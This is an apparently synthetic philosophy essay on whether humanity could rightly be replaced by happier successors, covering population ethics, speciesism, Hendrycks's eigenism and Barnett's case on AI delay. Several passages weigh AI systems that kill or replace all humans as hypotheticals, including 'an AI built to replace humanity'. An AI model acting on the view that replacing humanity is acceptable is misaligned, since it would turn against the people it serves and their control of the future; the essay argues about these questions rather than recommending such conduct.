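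Since the curve flattens, two small groups can count for more than one large group with the same total welfare. If each group contributes the square root of its total, a single group with a total of 1,000 contributes about 32. If a government then divides that group into bald people and everyone else, and oppresses the bald until the totals are 490 and 500, the two groups together contribute about 44, so the oppression looks like an improvement. To avoid this result, Hong proposes that we can't compare populations that contain different groups. Oppressing the bald then makes the world neither better nor worse, which he admits is unsavoury. A world of humans alone also can't be ranked against a world of humans and super-beneficiaries. But once both groups exist, it would usually be worse if the humans vanished.

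Counting by groups has two more drawbacks. The first is that a group's past counts towards its total, so the choice between giving a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or to someone else could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Hong thinks some attention to history is welcome because it helps explain why people might owe reparations to a group that is no longer poor. The second drawback is that if the curve were flat enough, which the square root and the logarithm aren't, it could be better to add one tolerably happy person to a tiny royal family than to double the welfare of a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

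Hong describes such results as sacrifices "for the sake of human survival", and says he is exploring what a defence of humanity based only on welfare would look like. The sacrifices are large relative to the protection this defence provides. With the square root, it may protect little more than the small human communities that Shiller was willing to keep anyway.

### Replacement by killing

Hong compares futures without asking how anyone would get from one to another, and Shiller rules out force. But if the right act is always the one that leads to the most welfare, as many utilitarians believe, killing everyone could be right. In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) defends negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. Philosophers often reject this view because it seems to imply that anyone who could painlessly kill everyone should do so. Knutsson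 replies that traditional utilitarianism has similar implications.

In a case called *Suboptimal Earth*, someone can kill everybody and replace them with new sentient beings, which would increase total welfare, perhaps only slightly. *Suboptimal Paradise* is the same except that nobody on Earth is suffering. Traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in both cases. It can even approve of killings that negative utilitarianism forbids. Suppose life on Earth would contain 500 units of happiness and 300 of suffering, while the successors' lives would contain 1,000 and 700. The replacement would raise the balance of happiness over suffering from 200 to 300, but it would also more than double the suffering.

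A utilitarian might reply that replacing humanity isn't as terrible as it sounds. The utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly about wiser successors who take our place, and he imagines a night sky in which every point of light is a blissful robot. But as far as Knutsson knows, Tännsjö has never defended killing people to make room for such successors, and he may have had a gradual, peaceful change in mind. Knutsson thinks killing is easiest to excuse when it prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down a badly injured animal or a police officer shoots a gunman. Creating extra happiness doesn't seem a good enough reason for killing.

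Another reply is that killing everyone is very unlikely to be the best option in practice. Other people would resist, and a utilitarian who wants to achieve anything needs their cooperation. An AI built to replace humanity might fail, or fill the universe with suffering. Knutsson agrees that a traditional utilitarian would plausibly do best to develop AI carefully and peacefully, but he thinks somebody might one day be confident enough in a violent plan that it would have higher expected welfare than the peaceful one. This reply also makes the case against mass murder depend on the chance that it will go wrong, when most people would object at least as strongly to a plan that was sure to work.

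Some utilitarians say that people do more good by developing firm dispositions, including a refusal to kill, than by calculating the effects of each act. Knutsson answers that on such a theory the killing would still be right whenever it produced the most welfare, even if good people could not bring themselves to do it. The best dispositions may also vary from person to person. If enough welfare were at stake, it might be best for a president or dictator to be willing to kill everyone.

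A believer in the total view who rejects consequentialism can reply more simply that the killing would be wrong because it would violate people's rights, even if the world were better afterwards. Knutsson's main point is about the choice between classical and negative utilitarianism, and at least one critic of negative utilitarianism concedes something close to it. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Johan Gustafsson grants that many common objections to the negative theory have counterparts against the classical one, and so do little to help choose between them.

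Killing also raises a difficulty for Shiller's principle. If happy successors would live for billions of years, eight billion deaths might be a "comparatively" small loss. Shiller clearly doesn't read the principle this way, since he requires humanity to end in relative comfort. But then living people's interests can block even an enormous gain for future beings. He would need to explain why their interest in staying alive can do this but their interest in humanity's survival can't.

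### What people want to last

Torres distinguishes the process of *going extinct* from the state of *being extinct*. Nearly everyone agrees that the process is bad if it involves suffering or early death. On *equivalence views*, nothing else about extinction is bad. On *further-loss views*, the state is bad as well, for example because there will be no more happy people or nobody will finish the work of science. On *pro-extinctionist views*, it would be better for humanity not to exist than to continue. Torres mostly accepts an equivalence view.

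These positions give different verdicts on a peaceful replacement. An equivalence theorist would see nothing bad in it if everybody freely chose not to have human children. Sidgwick thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes, but he would have been thinking of a further loss, the happiness of all later generations. Successors could make up for that loss and could finish the science too, but if human life itself is what matters, they couldn't make up for its loss. A pro-extinctionist might object most strongly. David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, so he should object to making the successors.

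A utilitarian's place in this scheme depends on what "humanity" means. Torres notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as intelligent life that originates on Earth. Under that definition, an AI that killed every human being could count as humanity, so humanity would not have gone extinct. If "humanity" means *Homo sapiens*, a utilitarian who welcomes replacement is a pro-extinctionist. So two people can agree that we must prevent human extinction and still hope for incompatible futures.

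Finneron-Burns uses examples in *‘Humanity’* to find out which meaning of the word fits what people care about. In one, a catastrophe leaves a man and a woman who can barely manage to stay alive and have children. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps under a worldwide tyranny. *Homo sapiens* survives in all three, but Finneron-Burns thinks these outcomes would not satisfy people who want humanity to last.

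This suggests that people mainly value what humans can do and how well they live. But if so, uploads or artificial minds with reason, culture and good lives would be enough, and many people would balk at that. Finneron-Burns therefore defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. By this definition, humanity would end if machines replaced humans, however brilliant and happy the machines were. She concludes that such a replacement would be no better than human extinction.

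The definition alone can't support that conclusion. Someone can agree that humanity would have ended in both cases and still be glad that somebody is enjoying life in one of them. It's also unclear whether flourishing belongs in the definition. If humanity ended under the tyranny, it would have to begin again when a later generation overthrew the tyrants. Flourishing seems more like a reason for wanting humanity to last than part of what humanity is.

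Finneron-Burns includes human bodies because our kinship with other humans matters to us. This plausibly describes what people value, but a utilitarian can accept it without changing her mind about which future is better. Other philosophers make the stronger claim that humanity's existence is valuable in itself. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues against giving humanity's existence any value beyond the welfare of future lives. If that is right, people who would refuse happier successors have to rely on their attachment to humanity rather than on a value that everyone ought to recognise.

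### Successors that people might accept

Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) begins with an argument at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. According to Business Insider, Google co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk answered that he was indeed pro-human. Alexander first thought the two men's values were irreconcilable, but then noticed that he could take either side, depending on what he imagined humanity's successors to be like.

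In Alexander's optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans stay on Earth or die out. The successors remember humans fondly, argue about politics, and make art that no human could understand. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something between the two by default. He doubts that people will avoid the choice by merging with AI. For about ten years after a computer first beat the world chess champion, teams of grandmasters and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing.

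Alexander thinks it might be a total loss if consciousness disappeared from the universe. The two standards mostly agree here. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on a proposal to prepare artificial successors in case humanity dies out, presents a thought experiment in which you could live extra years as a kind of sleepwalker. You might write a great novel, but no one, including you, would ever consciously read it. Few people would want those years. On some objective list theories, unconscious beings could still have knowledge or achievements that were good for them, but according to the commentary, these probably wouldn't be worth much without any experience.

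The two standards differ on whether individuality matters. Alexander would more readily hand over the future to many distinct individuals than to a single hive mind, whereas on the total view it makes no difference how many minds share a given amount of welfare. Art and philosophy matter to a utilitarian only if they make lives better, but they might reassure people who would hate to see them disappear from the galaxy. Alexander warns that we can't assume successors will have them. An AI whose only goal is making paperclips, for example, would need physics but might have no use for music.

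Alexander's list doesn't include love, though Shiller hopes that artificial creatures could fall in love and be caring and loyal. This might console someone who only wants there to be love in the world. It would be less consoling to a woman who wants to love her own grandchildren, because the successors' love would be for one another. She might care more about whether the successors looked after the last humans.

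People also care how the successors come to power. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and their technology is far ahead of ours, but he bets that even Page would want humans to fight back. Alexander doesn't think fighting back has to be speciesist, any more than it was racist for Native Americans to resist colonists who wanted to wipe them out. People have rights to life, liberty and property, and he would be most willing to accept AI successors if they didn't use force. A utilitarian who recognises no such rights would have to weigh the aliens' gains against everything humans would lose.

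Rights can explain why humans may resist an invasion without giving humans special importance, since the aliens would have the same rights against us. But rights don't explain why someone might still object if humans stopped having children and gently died out, and conscious, curious and loving individuals took their place. The surveys of opinion about extinction didn't cover such a case. Someone who still objected couldn't complain that the successors lacked something valuable or had wronged anybody. The objection would come either from attachment to humanity because it already exists and is familiar, or from partiality to one's own species.

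## Whether favouring humans is a prejudice

Someone who would reject kind, conscious and happier successors because they aren't human may be showing a legitimate loyalty or a bias she should try to overcome. If it is a bias, the speciesism that psychologists find in surveys is a widespread mistake, and the gap between human values and the utilitarian standard comes from a fault in what people value. Otherwise, the utilitarian standard may leave out something that matters.

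### The comparison with racism

Peter Singer argued in *All Animals are Equal* that speciesism follows the same pattern as racism and sexism. The racist gives more weight to the interests of his own race when they conflict with another's, the sexist does the same for his own sex, and most humans do it for their own species. Suppose a doctor has one dose of painkiller and two patients in equal pain. If she gives it to one patient only because he is white, people will object that his race is irrelevant. On Singer's view, giving it to a human rather than a dog only because he is human is no more justified.

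People often reply that humans can reason, talk and plan, but most people don't rely on those abilities when they favour humans. Newborn babies and some people with severe dementia lack them, yet hardly anyone would give the painkiller to the dog instead. Singer thinks mental abilities do matter to how serious it is to kill a being, but that we should judge by the abilities the individual actually has, whatever its species.

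Barnett objects to valuing the species apart from its members. People might want humanity to survive because they don't want to die, or because they want the future to contain happiness. Barnett asks why anyone who had neither reason would want to preserve an abstract category. In his example, someone who put the species first might delay a cure for ageing by a century, and let billions of people die, to lower the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would be expected to save 80 million of them. She would be giving up many living people for each one she expected to save, for the sake of later humans or of the species itself.

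This is a real drawback, but caring about something abstract isn't necessarily confused. A language is abstract too, and the valley's last speakers wanted their language to survive as well as to be happy themselves. Barnett would need to explain why such attachments shouldn't count, without assuming that only individual welfare counts.

### No view from the universe

Bernard Williams defends favouring humans in his essay *The Human Prejudice*. He begins with the old belief that human beings have a definite importance in the scheme of things. Some Renaissance writers thought it was very great. Martin Luther thought humanity was wretched, but also that its wretchedness mattered enormously to God. Bertrand Russell dwelt on how tiny and short-lived people are in the universe, and Williams suspects that he made a version of the same mistake, since humans can only fail a test of cosmic importance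 if there is such a test. If there isn't, they are neither important nor unimportant to the universe, and they can still be important to one another.

People can rush to rescue human beings from a burning building because humans matter more *to us*, without believing that humans matter more than other creatures in an absolute sense. Williams thought his opponents were the ones with an inflated idea of their values. According to a description of his lecture in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he accused them of trying to project human attitudes onto the universe.

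Williams also denies that loyalty to humans works the way racism does. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they rarely cited race or sex alone. They claimed that black people or women were intellectually or morally weaker, which was false and helped keep the racists and sexists in power. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without any such support, and it is hard to see what support would help. Someone who uses insecticide could not easily defend it by saying that it is simply better for humans to flourish than insects, because insects are among the most spectacular products of evolution and there is no outside judge to rank humans above them.

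Another difference is that oppressed people can speak for themselves. A white man who thinks the only question is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced. According to Williams, that is the only possible question with animals, because they can't take part in the argument.

These differences don't prove that the humanist is free of prejudice. Williams admits that a critic could treat the lack of further reasons as a sign of how deep the prejudice goes, and babies can't take part in arguments either. His stronger argument is to ask the critic why self-awareness should count when being human doesn't. If the critic answers that we care about self-awareness, then being human should count too, because we also care about human beings. If the critic answers that a universe with more self-awareness is simply better, they are again relying on a belief in cosmic importance.

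Utilitarians often reply by describing an ideal observer who knows everything and favours nobody. Our sympathy fades with distance, and the observer is supposed to show us what it would be like without that distortion. Williams argues that if you could take in the suffering of every creature on Earth for even a few seconds, you would find it an unbearable nightmare and would destroy the planet if you had the power. He concludes that we must care selectively to stay sane. He doesn't think this excuses cruelty, and he says people can and should extend their sympathies to animals. He also thinks critics of speciesism often have a point about particular policies.

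### The aliens who think we should go

Williams then imagines several kinds of alien. Hostile aliens who try to eat us are an easy case, because we don't need to debate their rights. Others are kind but unforgettably disgusting, and want to live closely with us. The most difficult aliens are pleasant, fair-minded and better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to instability, so they propose to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities.

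Some humans would agree on principle, and Williams calls them collaborators. The resisters would campaign under slogans like "Defend humanity", appealing to loyalty to their species much as people threatened with assimilation appeal to loyalty to their culture. Williams thinks we already have this ethical idea and use it constantly, but seldom need to spell it out because no other creature on Earth can be moved by the thought of its own species.

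Suppose the aliens go further and decide that our prejudices are incurable, so that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Williams doesn't claim that wise aliens would reach this conclusion, or that the collaborators would have to accept it. But a collaborator who hesitated couldn't rule out that her hesitation was one more self-serving prejudice. Williams says that "Which side are you on?" then seems to be the only question left.

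A collaborator could still appeal to the right not to be killed, as Scott Alexander does when he imagines an alien fleet, but she could not use that right to object to a peaceful end to humanity.

### Singer's and Savulescu's replies

Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams and quotes the replies of Williams's two main critics, Singer and Julian Savulescu. Singer answers the question about sides by saying "I'm on the side that does what is right." He finds it far-fetched that a fair judge could see no alternative to removing us. But if there were none, he thinks we should reject the instinct to stand by our species, just as we should reject the instinct to stand by our tribe. This answer is honest and consistent, but it won't persuade Williams, who doubts that anything is right from no one's point of view.

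Singer and Savulescu say that the ideal observer argument works only against negative utilitarians. They argue that an observer who takes in all the pain should also take in all the pleasure, and would want to destroy the planet only if the pain were greater. Grau replies that anybody who felt all that pain would be too tormented for the pleasure to console them. He compares this to Ivan's question in *The Brothers Karamazov*, whether you would create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death.

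Singer and Savulescu have the stronger argument here. A transport minister couldn't do her job if she grieved for every road death as she would for her own child, but she can still use the casualty figures to decide which junction to rebuild. The total isn't a bad measure of which outcome is better just because nobody could bear to *feel* it. But Williams does show that utilitarians shouldn't present the total as what a decent person would feel if she were better informed.

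Savulescu also questions the contrast with racism. A racist could treat race as a basic reason that needs no support, and a humanist could make up bad excuses, such as that only humans have souls. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes have usually worked, not how they must work. That is fair to Williams, but the contrast is then weak, because a racist who dropped his false theories and just said "I prefer my own" would be just as prejudiced.

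Savulescu often argues that species is arbitrary because it comes down to chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. If we discovered that half our neighbours were made of silicon rather than carbon, we probably wouldn't care much, and he takes this to show that species doesn't matter. Grau thinks we would still regard them as human beings. The everyday idea of a human being is older than genetics, and it guides how we behave. For example, we don't eat our dead, even though they can't suffer or reason.

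This is a good defence of loyalty to humans, but it makes who counts as human less clear. If silicon neighbours can be human beings in the sense that matters, perhaps uploads can be too, or artificial children who grew up in human families. Such loyalty would give people a reason to resist the alien fleet, but perhaps not Shiller's gentle replacement of biological children with artificial ones.

Savulescu accepts that humans could be justified in fighting off a superior being who wanted to kill them for the sake of a better world, but only because self-interest can give people reasons that compete with their moral duty. Grau objects that this changes the subject, since Williams was asking whether resistance could be *morally* right. Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) also defends Williams, and calls Savulescu's attack the most thorough.

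### Persons rather than humans

Shelly Kagan writes in *What's wrong with speciesism?* (2016) that he long found Singer's charge of speciesism compelling, but came to suspect that most people aren't speciesists. Superman comes from another planet, yet people don't think his pain matters less than a human's. Perhaps they care about *persons*, meaning beings who are aware of themselves as continuing through time, which would explain why they think Superman counts for more than a pig.

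The view that only persons count for more wouldn't explain why people also give more weight to a man than to a pig when the man's brain was so badly damaged at birth that he never became a person. Kagan therefore suggests *modal personism*, the view that a being counts for more if it is a person or could have been one. On this view, the man counts for more than the pig because he, unlike the pig, could have been a person if his birth had gone well.

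Kagan also thinks that Singer fails to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice. According to GREEA's *New paper of F. Jaquet*, the philosopher François Jaquet treats this criticism as a dilemma about Singer's principle of equal consideration. If the principle allows no exceptions, it faces counterexamples. For instance, a drunk driver's pain must get the same priority as the equal pain of the pedestrian he hit, and many people would disagree. If the principle allows exceptions for morally relevant differences, a speciesist will say that species is one of them, so Singer's argument assumes what it needs to prove. Singer's reply, *Why Speciesism is Wrong* (2016), says that Kagan has misconstrued both the principle and the argument. Singer adds that Kagan's alternative resembles the view, long defended by natural law philosophers and long criticised by others, that your interests count for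 more if typical adults of your species are persons.

Other critics ask whether modal personism protects the people it seems designed to protect. Some humans are born without the genes needed to grow a brain that could support a person's mental life. Jeff McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’* (2015), accepts that someone who is already a person could have become severely impaired. But he thinks it is a very different claim that a person could have come into existence with a body that lacked those genes. If that is impossible, these humans could never have been persons, and Kagan's view would give them no more weight than it gives a pig.

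It is also unclear why it should matter what a being could have become. A woman who could have become a doctor but did not has no right to write prescriptions. *Pessimism About Motivating Modal Personism*, by Adam James Roberts, doubts that anyone can offer more than a bare intuition that possible personhood counts. In *Moral Status, Luck, and Modal Capacities* (2021), Harry Lloyd argues that intuition gives less support than Kagan supposes to the idea that a harm is worse for a human than an equally severe harm is for a dog. *Kagan on Speciesism and Modal Personism*, by Doran Smolkin, defends what Smolkin takes to be the best version of Kagan's view, but raises problems that he finds hard to answer.

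Modal personism matches what people think about the Superman case better than it matches the results of experiments by Caviola and colleagues, in which most participants put humans ahead of extraterrestrials with equal or greater mental ability. Even if it is true, it ranks humans above pigs but not above other persons. An artificial successor who could reason and remember its past would therefore count for as much as the human it replaced.

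### If value exists independently of us

Singer and Williams disagree partly about what values are. *Moral realists* believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. If they are right, everyone could be wrong about what matters, just as everyone was once wrong about the Earth's place in the universe. *Anti-realists* deny that such moral truths exist, so on their view people's values can't be wrong in this way.

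Sidgwick was a realist who thought careful reflection could show that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend him in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), partly by asking where our moral beliefs come from. Natural selection would have made people favour their own children and their own group whether or not those people mattered more, so strong feelings of partiality are poor evidence that partiality is right. But natural selection is unlikely to have favoured ancestors who cared about distant strangers as much as about their own families. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that the belief in equal concern probably comes from reason, and that we can trust it more.

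If this argument works, it explains how most people could be mistaken to favour humans. But the utilitarian also needs the belief that pain is bad, which natural selection easily explains. De Lazari-Radek and Singer say that we know pain is bad from what it is like to feel it. That may be so, but each of us feels only her own pain, and concluding that everyone's pain matters equally still depends on the disputed principle. Belief in equal concern may also have sources other than reason and natural selection. People who traded with strangers, or belonged to religions that welcomed converts, may have come to like the idea for reasons that had little to do with its truth.

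Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, has a different worry about Sidgwick's standpoint, which he argues requires people to separate their moral theory from the dispositions that make them who they are. A father might love his son but believe that parental love is justified only because it tends to raise total welfare. He can't love the boy *for that reason*, so he has to put the theory aside whenever he is being a good father. The utilitarian may then decide that the theory does the most good if few people know about it. This would make the theory strange to live by, but a realist can reply that it could still be true.

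On the anti-realist view, the utilitarian standard is one set of human values among others, which Sidgwick and Singer hold but most people don't. Utilitarians can still criticise people who don't share their standard, but they can't say that those people have overlooked a fact about value. The anti-realist view doesn't make loyalty to humans the correct position either, because someone who cares equally about every creature isn't making a mistake.

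Anti-realists, like defenders of dispositional theories, can still say that people are wrong about their own values. As Grau explains, Williams thought that a person has a reason to do something only if she could reach it by sound deliberation from what already motivates her, including her loyalties and emotional habits as well as her desires. Ruth may well have such a reason to stop buying bacon from crated pigs, but a man who has no sympathy for pigs, and no concern that could lead him to feel any, may not. Savulescu finds this unacceptable because he thinks the badness of pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it.

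But Grau points out that even if reasons like that exist, there could equally be one for humans to care about humanity. A realist can believe that parents truly ought to put their own children first, and an anti-realist can be a utilitarian. So getting from realism to the utilitarian standard, or from anti-realism to loyalty, requires a further argument about what matters.

### Keeping what already exists

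One such argument for attachment comes from the socialist political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias in favour of existing valuable things in *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011). Suppose a museum could exchange a fine old painting for a slightly better new one, but only if someone burned the old one. If only the amount of beauty in the museum matters, the director should agree. Cohen thought most of us would refuse, and rightly, because we value the painting itself and not just the amount of value in it.

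He distinguished this from valuing something because of a personal connection to it. A man may treasure a worn-out pencil sharpener that he has used for forty years, without thinking that anybody else should. But everyone has some reason to want the painting to survive.

Cohen's bias gives people a way to resist replacement without claiming that humans are better than their successors, because humanity would only have to be valuable and already exist. The bias doesn't depend on species, since a society of happy robots would have the same reason to refuse replacement. A utilitarian also can't dismiss it as a failure to notice the gains, because the museum director knows that the new painting is better.

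But Cohen accepted that a large enough improvement could justify a loss, and he didn't say how large, while defenders of replacement promise enormous improvements. His argument clearly counts against killing living people to make room for happier ones. It is harder to apply to a peaceful end to humanity, because everyone alive now will die within a century or so anyway and new people would ordinarily take their places. The argument counts against such an end only if humanity itself is one of the valuable things that exist, as a college or a language might be, and Barnett would deny that it is.

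In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler argues that living people depend on those who come after them. He asks you to imagine that you will live out a normal life but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your death. He expects that most people would be appalled, and that many would see less point in work such as medical research. This reaction might be grief for your children, who would die early, so Scheffler also considers P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no more babies are born. Nobody there dies early, but he finds it plausible that people would still sink into apathy and despair. He concludes that our confidence in what we do depends on strangers who don't exist yet, perhaps more than on our own survival.

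If Scheffler is right, people couldn't stop wanting humanity to continue and still keep everything else they care about, so the wish is more than an isolated preference for their own kind. He also thinks that valuing something normally involves wanting it to last. If a farmer said she treasured the valley's festivals but didn't mind whether they ended tomorrow, her listeners would wonder what she meant.

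But Scheffler's stories include no successors of any kind. Artificial minds could finish a cancer researcher's work, but a man restoring his family's farm might be content only if his own descendants took it over. Scheffler's argument therefore gives people a strong reason to want somebody to carry on what they care about, but only in some cases a reason to want that somebody to be human.

### Weighting welfare by connection

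Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, tries to put attachment into a formula. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, started from a puzzle about artificial minds, which people can copy, pause and merge. It is hard to say which of a thousand copies an AI should regard as itself. Hendrycks takes from Derek Parfit the idea that what matters in identity comes in degrees, and proposes that concern should come in degrees as well. An agent *u* should judge an outcome by

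S = Σ cᵢ × wᵢ

where *w* is each being's welfare and *c* is that being's *connectedness* to *u*, meaning how much of *u*'s identity it carries. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for herself and 0 for everyone else. A utilitarian gives everyone the same *c*. Hendrycks wants something in between, with high values for people who share one's memories, projects and history.

He measures how connected beings are by the information they share, and divides the credit for each piece of information equally among all who carry it. A memory that only Ruth and her sister share therefore connects them much more strongly than a language with a million speakers connects Ruth to any one of those speakers.

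Hendrycks roughly estimates that a typical person's *c* is 0.577 for herself, 0.085 for her only child, and 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ for a foreign stranger. Suppose these estimates fit Ruth, and she could add 10 units of welfare either to her child or to each of a thousand foreign strangers. The child's gain would be worth 0.85 to her, and the strangers' combined gains about 0.000000006. Even if all 7.8 billion foreigners in the estimate gained 10 units each, their combined gains would be worth only 0.049 to her, about a seventeenth as much as the child's.

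Hardly anybody is as partial as this. The people who divided imaginary money in the survey by Cappelen and colleagues gave someone closer to them about 1.7 times a stranger's weight. Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative, and he adds that people have further reasons not to harm strangers, because everyone gains from living in a society that condemns cruelty. But he also presents the general shape of the estimates as a match for everyday moral intuition, and on strangers it is a poor match. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, complains that one person's enjoyment of a meal would matter more than feeding everyone in India. (The post says that you matter about 360 billion times more than a foreign stranger. The figures in Hendrycks's table make it about 916 billion.)

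### Eigenism and replacement

Hendrycks intends the theory to protect communities too. He says a mayor of Chicago would betray the city by selling its parks to buy a supercomputer that felt vast amounts of bliss, because the machine has no part in the city's shared life. Utilitarians can agree that mayors shouldn't do this, since cities go better when officials look after their own residents. But they would deny that the bliss's lack of connection to Chicago makes it count for less.

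He also thinks that dividing credit prevents the replacement of humanity. Suppose ten humans have a welfare of 60 each, and half of what makes up their community is generic, like basic reasoning and common knowledge, which any newcomer would also have. The other half is distinctive, and each human carries a tenth of it. Each human's connectedness to the community is then 0.05 for the distinctive half plus 0.05 for the generic half, or 0.1. If twenty newcomers arrive, thirty beings share the credit for the generic half, and each gets about 0.017 for it.

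| Future | Total welfare | Connected welfare (S) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten humans at 60 | 600 | 60 |
| The same humans, plus twenty newcomers at 50 | 1,600 | 56.7 |
| Twenty newcomers at 50, no humans | 1,000 | 25 |
| Twenty newcomers at 6,000, no humans | 120,000 | 3,000 |

The theory rules out replacing the humans with newcomers whose welfare is 50, even a trillion of them, because they would have to share the same half of the credit. But in this example it favours replacement whenever the newcomers' welfare is above 120, since S is then higher without the humans. If only 1% of the community's pattern were generic, the newcomers would need a welfare above 6,000, which is the level of the super-beneficiaries in Hong's hundred swaps. The theory therefore protects humanity much better against replacement by huge numbers of barely happy successors than against replacement by extremely happy ones.

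The second row of the table illustrates the blog's objection about added lives. The humans lose nothing and the newcomers have good lives, but S falls from 60 to 56.7 because some of the credit moves from happier beings to slightly less happy ones. The reverse happens when everyone is miserable. If the ten humans live at −50 and twenty newcomers arrive at −20, S rises from −50 to −40, although total misery increases from 500 units to 900. The average view has the same defect.

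The blog's objection about copies is just as serious. Hendrycks wants deleting 999 of a thousand identical AIs to be more like closing browser tabs than killing 999 people, so in his theory copies share the original's credit. This may seem reasonable if nothing unique disappears, but it also means that if a man is being tortured and somebody makes a million exact copies of him, all suffering as he does, the torture of all million and one men counts as no worse than the torture of one. And if the universe is infinite and contains endless copies of everyone on Earth, the theory implies that nobody here matters at all.

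Hendrycks says that the penalty for redundancy isn't essential to eigenism. Without it, though, replacing the humans in the example with a larger number of newcomers would be an improvement. Each human would have a connectedness of 0.55 and each newcomer 0.5, so ten humans at 60 would count for 330 and twenty newcomers at 50 for 500. The penalty stops large numbers from justifying replacement, but it also makes Bob's copies count for nothing.

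*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* also objects to caring about people because they carry one's own pattern. On that view, it argues, a mother has more reason to help whichever of her children is more like her, and her reason to help either is a kind of self-interest, when she should help them for their own sakes. The view could also give her a slightly stronger reason to help strangers of her own race. Hendrycks says that traits like race provide only negligible reasons because so many people share them, but according to the blog they should provide none.

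Hendrycks could drop resemblance and count only shared history, which already contributes most to his estimates. An adopted daughter would then matter to her mother because of the years they had spent together, however different they were. But most people share no more history with a stranger on another continent than with a newly built machine, so anyone who wanted to put the stranger first would need another reason.

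## What to do when the two standards disagree

People who fund AI research or vote on laws about it have to act before anyone settles whether loyalty to humans is a prejudice. Barnett's 2024 post included a table of what three moral views imply about whether to work on making AI systems share human preferences and whether to delay advanced AI.

| Moral view | Making AI share human preferences | Delaying advanced AI |
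|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian standard, over the very long run | Unclear, plausibly close to neutral | Unclear, plausibly neutral if the delay is for the sake of alignment |
| Preserving the human species | Clearly valuable | Clearly valuable if AI poses any real risk to the species |
| Care for people alive now or soon | Clearly valuable | Probably harmful if the risk of extinction is below one in three |

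The utilitarian row rests on Barnett's argument that AIs with their own preferences might live as well as AIs with ours. If alignment work is close to neutral, so is delaying AI to do more of it. Someone who wants to preserve the species will favour alignment, because people badly want not to die, and AIs that shared this wish would protect them. She can also accept a long delay, which may deprive individuals of a cure but does not harm the species. Someone who cares about existing people also wants aligned AI but objects to the delay, because those people may miss the cure.

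People's values don't have their own row. Most living people want to stay alive and prosper, and they also want humanity to continue after them, so their values fall partly in the second row and partly in the third. Both rows support alignment, but they conflict over delay. To learn what people's values imply about delay, we would have to ask how much wealth and lifespan they would give up to make humanity safer.

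### The one-in-three figure

Barnett took his threshold from a model by the economist Charles Jones, which weighs the chance that AI makes people much richer against the chance that it kills everyone. The result depends on the *curvature of utility*, meaning how quickly the benefit of extra spending shrinks as people spend more.

Suppose a life at today's level of spending is worth 6 units and death is worth 0. These numbers are illustrative, not Jones's. If benefit grows with the logarithm of spending, becoming twenty times richer adds about 3 units, making a life worth about 9. A woman who accepts a one-in-three risk of death to become that rich can expect two thirds of 9, or about 6, the same as if she had refused. If instead the benefit levels off, so that a life with *m* times today's spending is worth 7 − 1/*m*, twenty times the spending adds only 0.95. Because no amount of spending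 could add more than 1, she should refuse any risk of death above one in seven, even for infinite wealth.

Economists measure this curvature with a coefficient, which is 1 for the logarithm and 2 for the curve that levels off. Jones found that gambles with a one-in-three chance of extinction can be worth taking at 1, but people should be much more cautious at 2 or above. The exception is AI that also prevents deaths. If it doubled everyone's lifespan without making anybody richer, a life in the example would be worth 12 units instead of 6, and a risk of up to one in two would be acceptable at any curvature. Barnett's threshold therefore requires either the logarithm or large gains in lifespan, which he thinks highly plausible. In a later post he used more cautious figures and said that faster AI development looks like the pragmatic personal choice for people who put the risk below about 15%.

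Barnett compares the gamble to driving, which people accept despite a lifetime risk of death above 1%. But drivers choose to drive, whereas a company that builds dangerous AI decides for everybody whether to take the risk. An eighty-year-old might accept a one-in-three risk to get a cure for ageing, while her granddaughter, with seventy good years ahead, might refuse it.

A person can also think a gamble is worth taking and still prefer to wait for better odds. About 60 million people die each year, so delaying AI by a year would lose at most 60 million lives that it could have saved. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves about 80 million living people in expectation, as in Barnett's example of the cure for ageing. The delay is therefore worth it if it lowers the risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. Barnett accepts that a brief pause could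 benefit existing people if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

### AI and the asteroid

In the later post, Barnett criticised effective altruists who defend delaying AI on utilitarian grounds. They usually argue that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all the future's potential value, so even a tiny reduction in its probability matters more than faster progress. They add that delaying AI would reduce that probability.

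Barnett accepts this reasoning for a giant asteroid, which would leave nobody behind, but AIs that wiped out humanity might build a civilisation across many galaxies. He compares this to how one generation ordinarily dies and another takes over, and concludes that the usual case for delay depends on valuing the human species as a category. He still thinks human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed.

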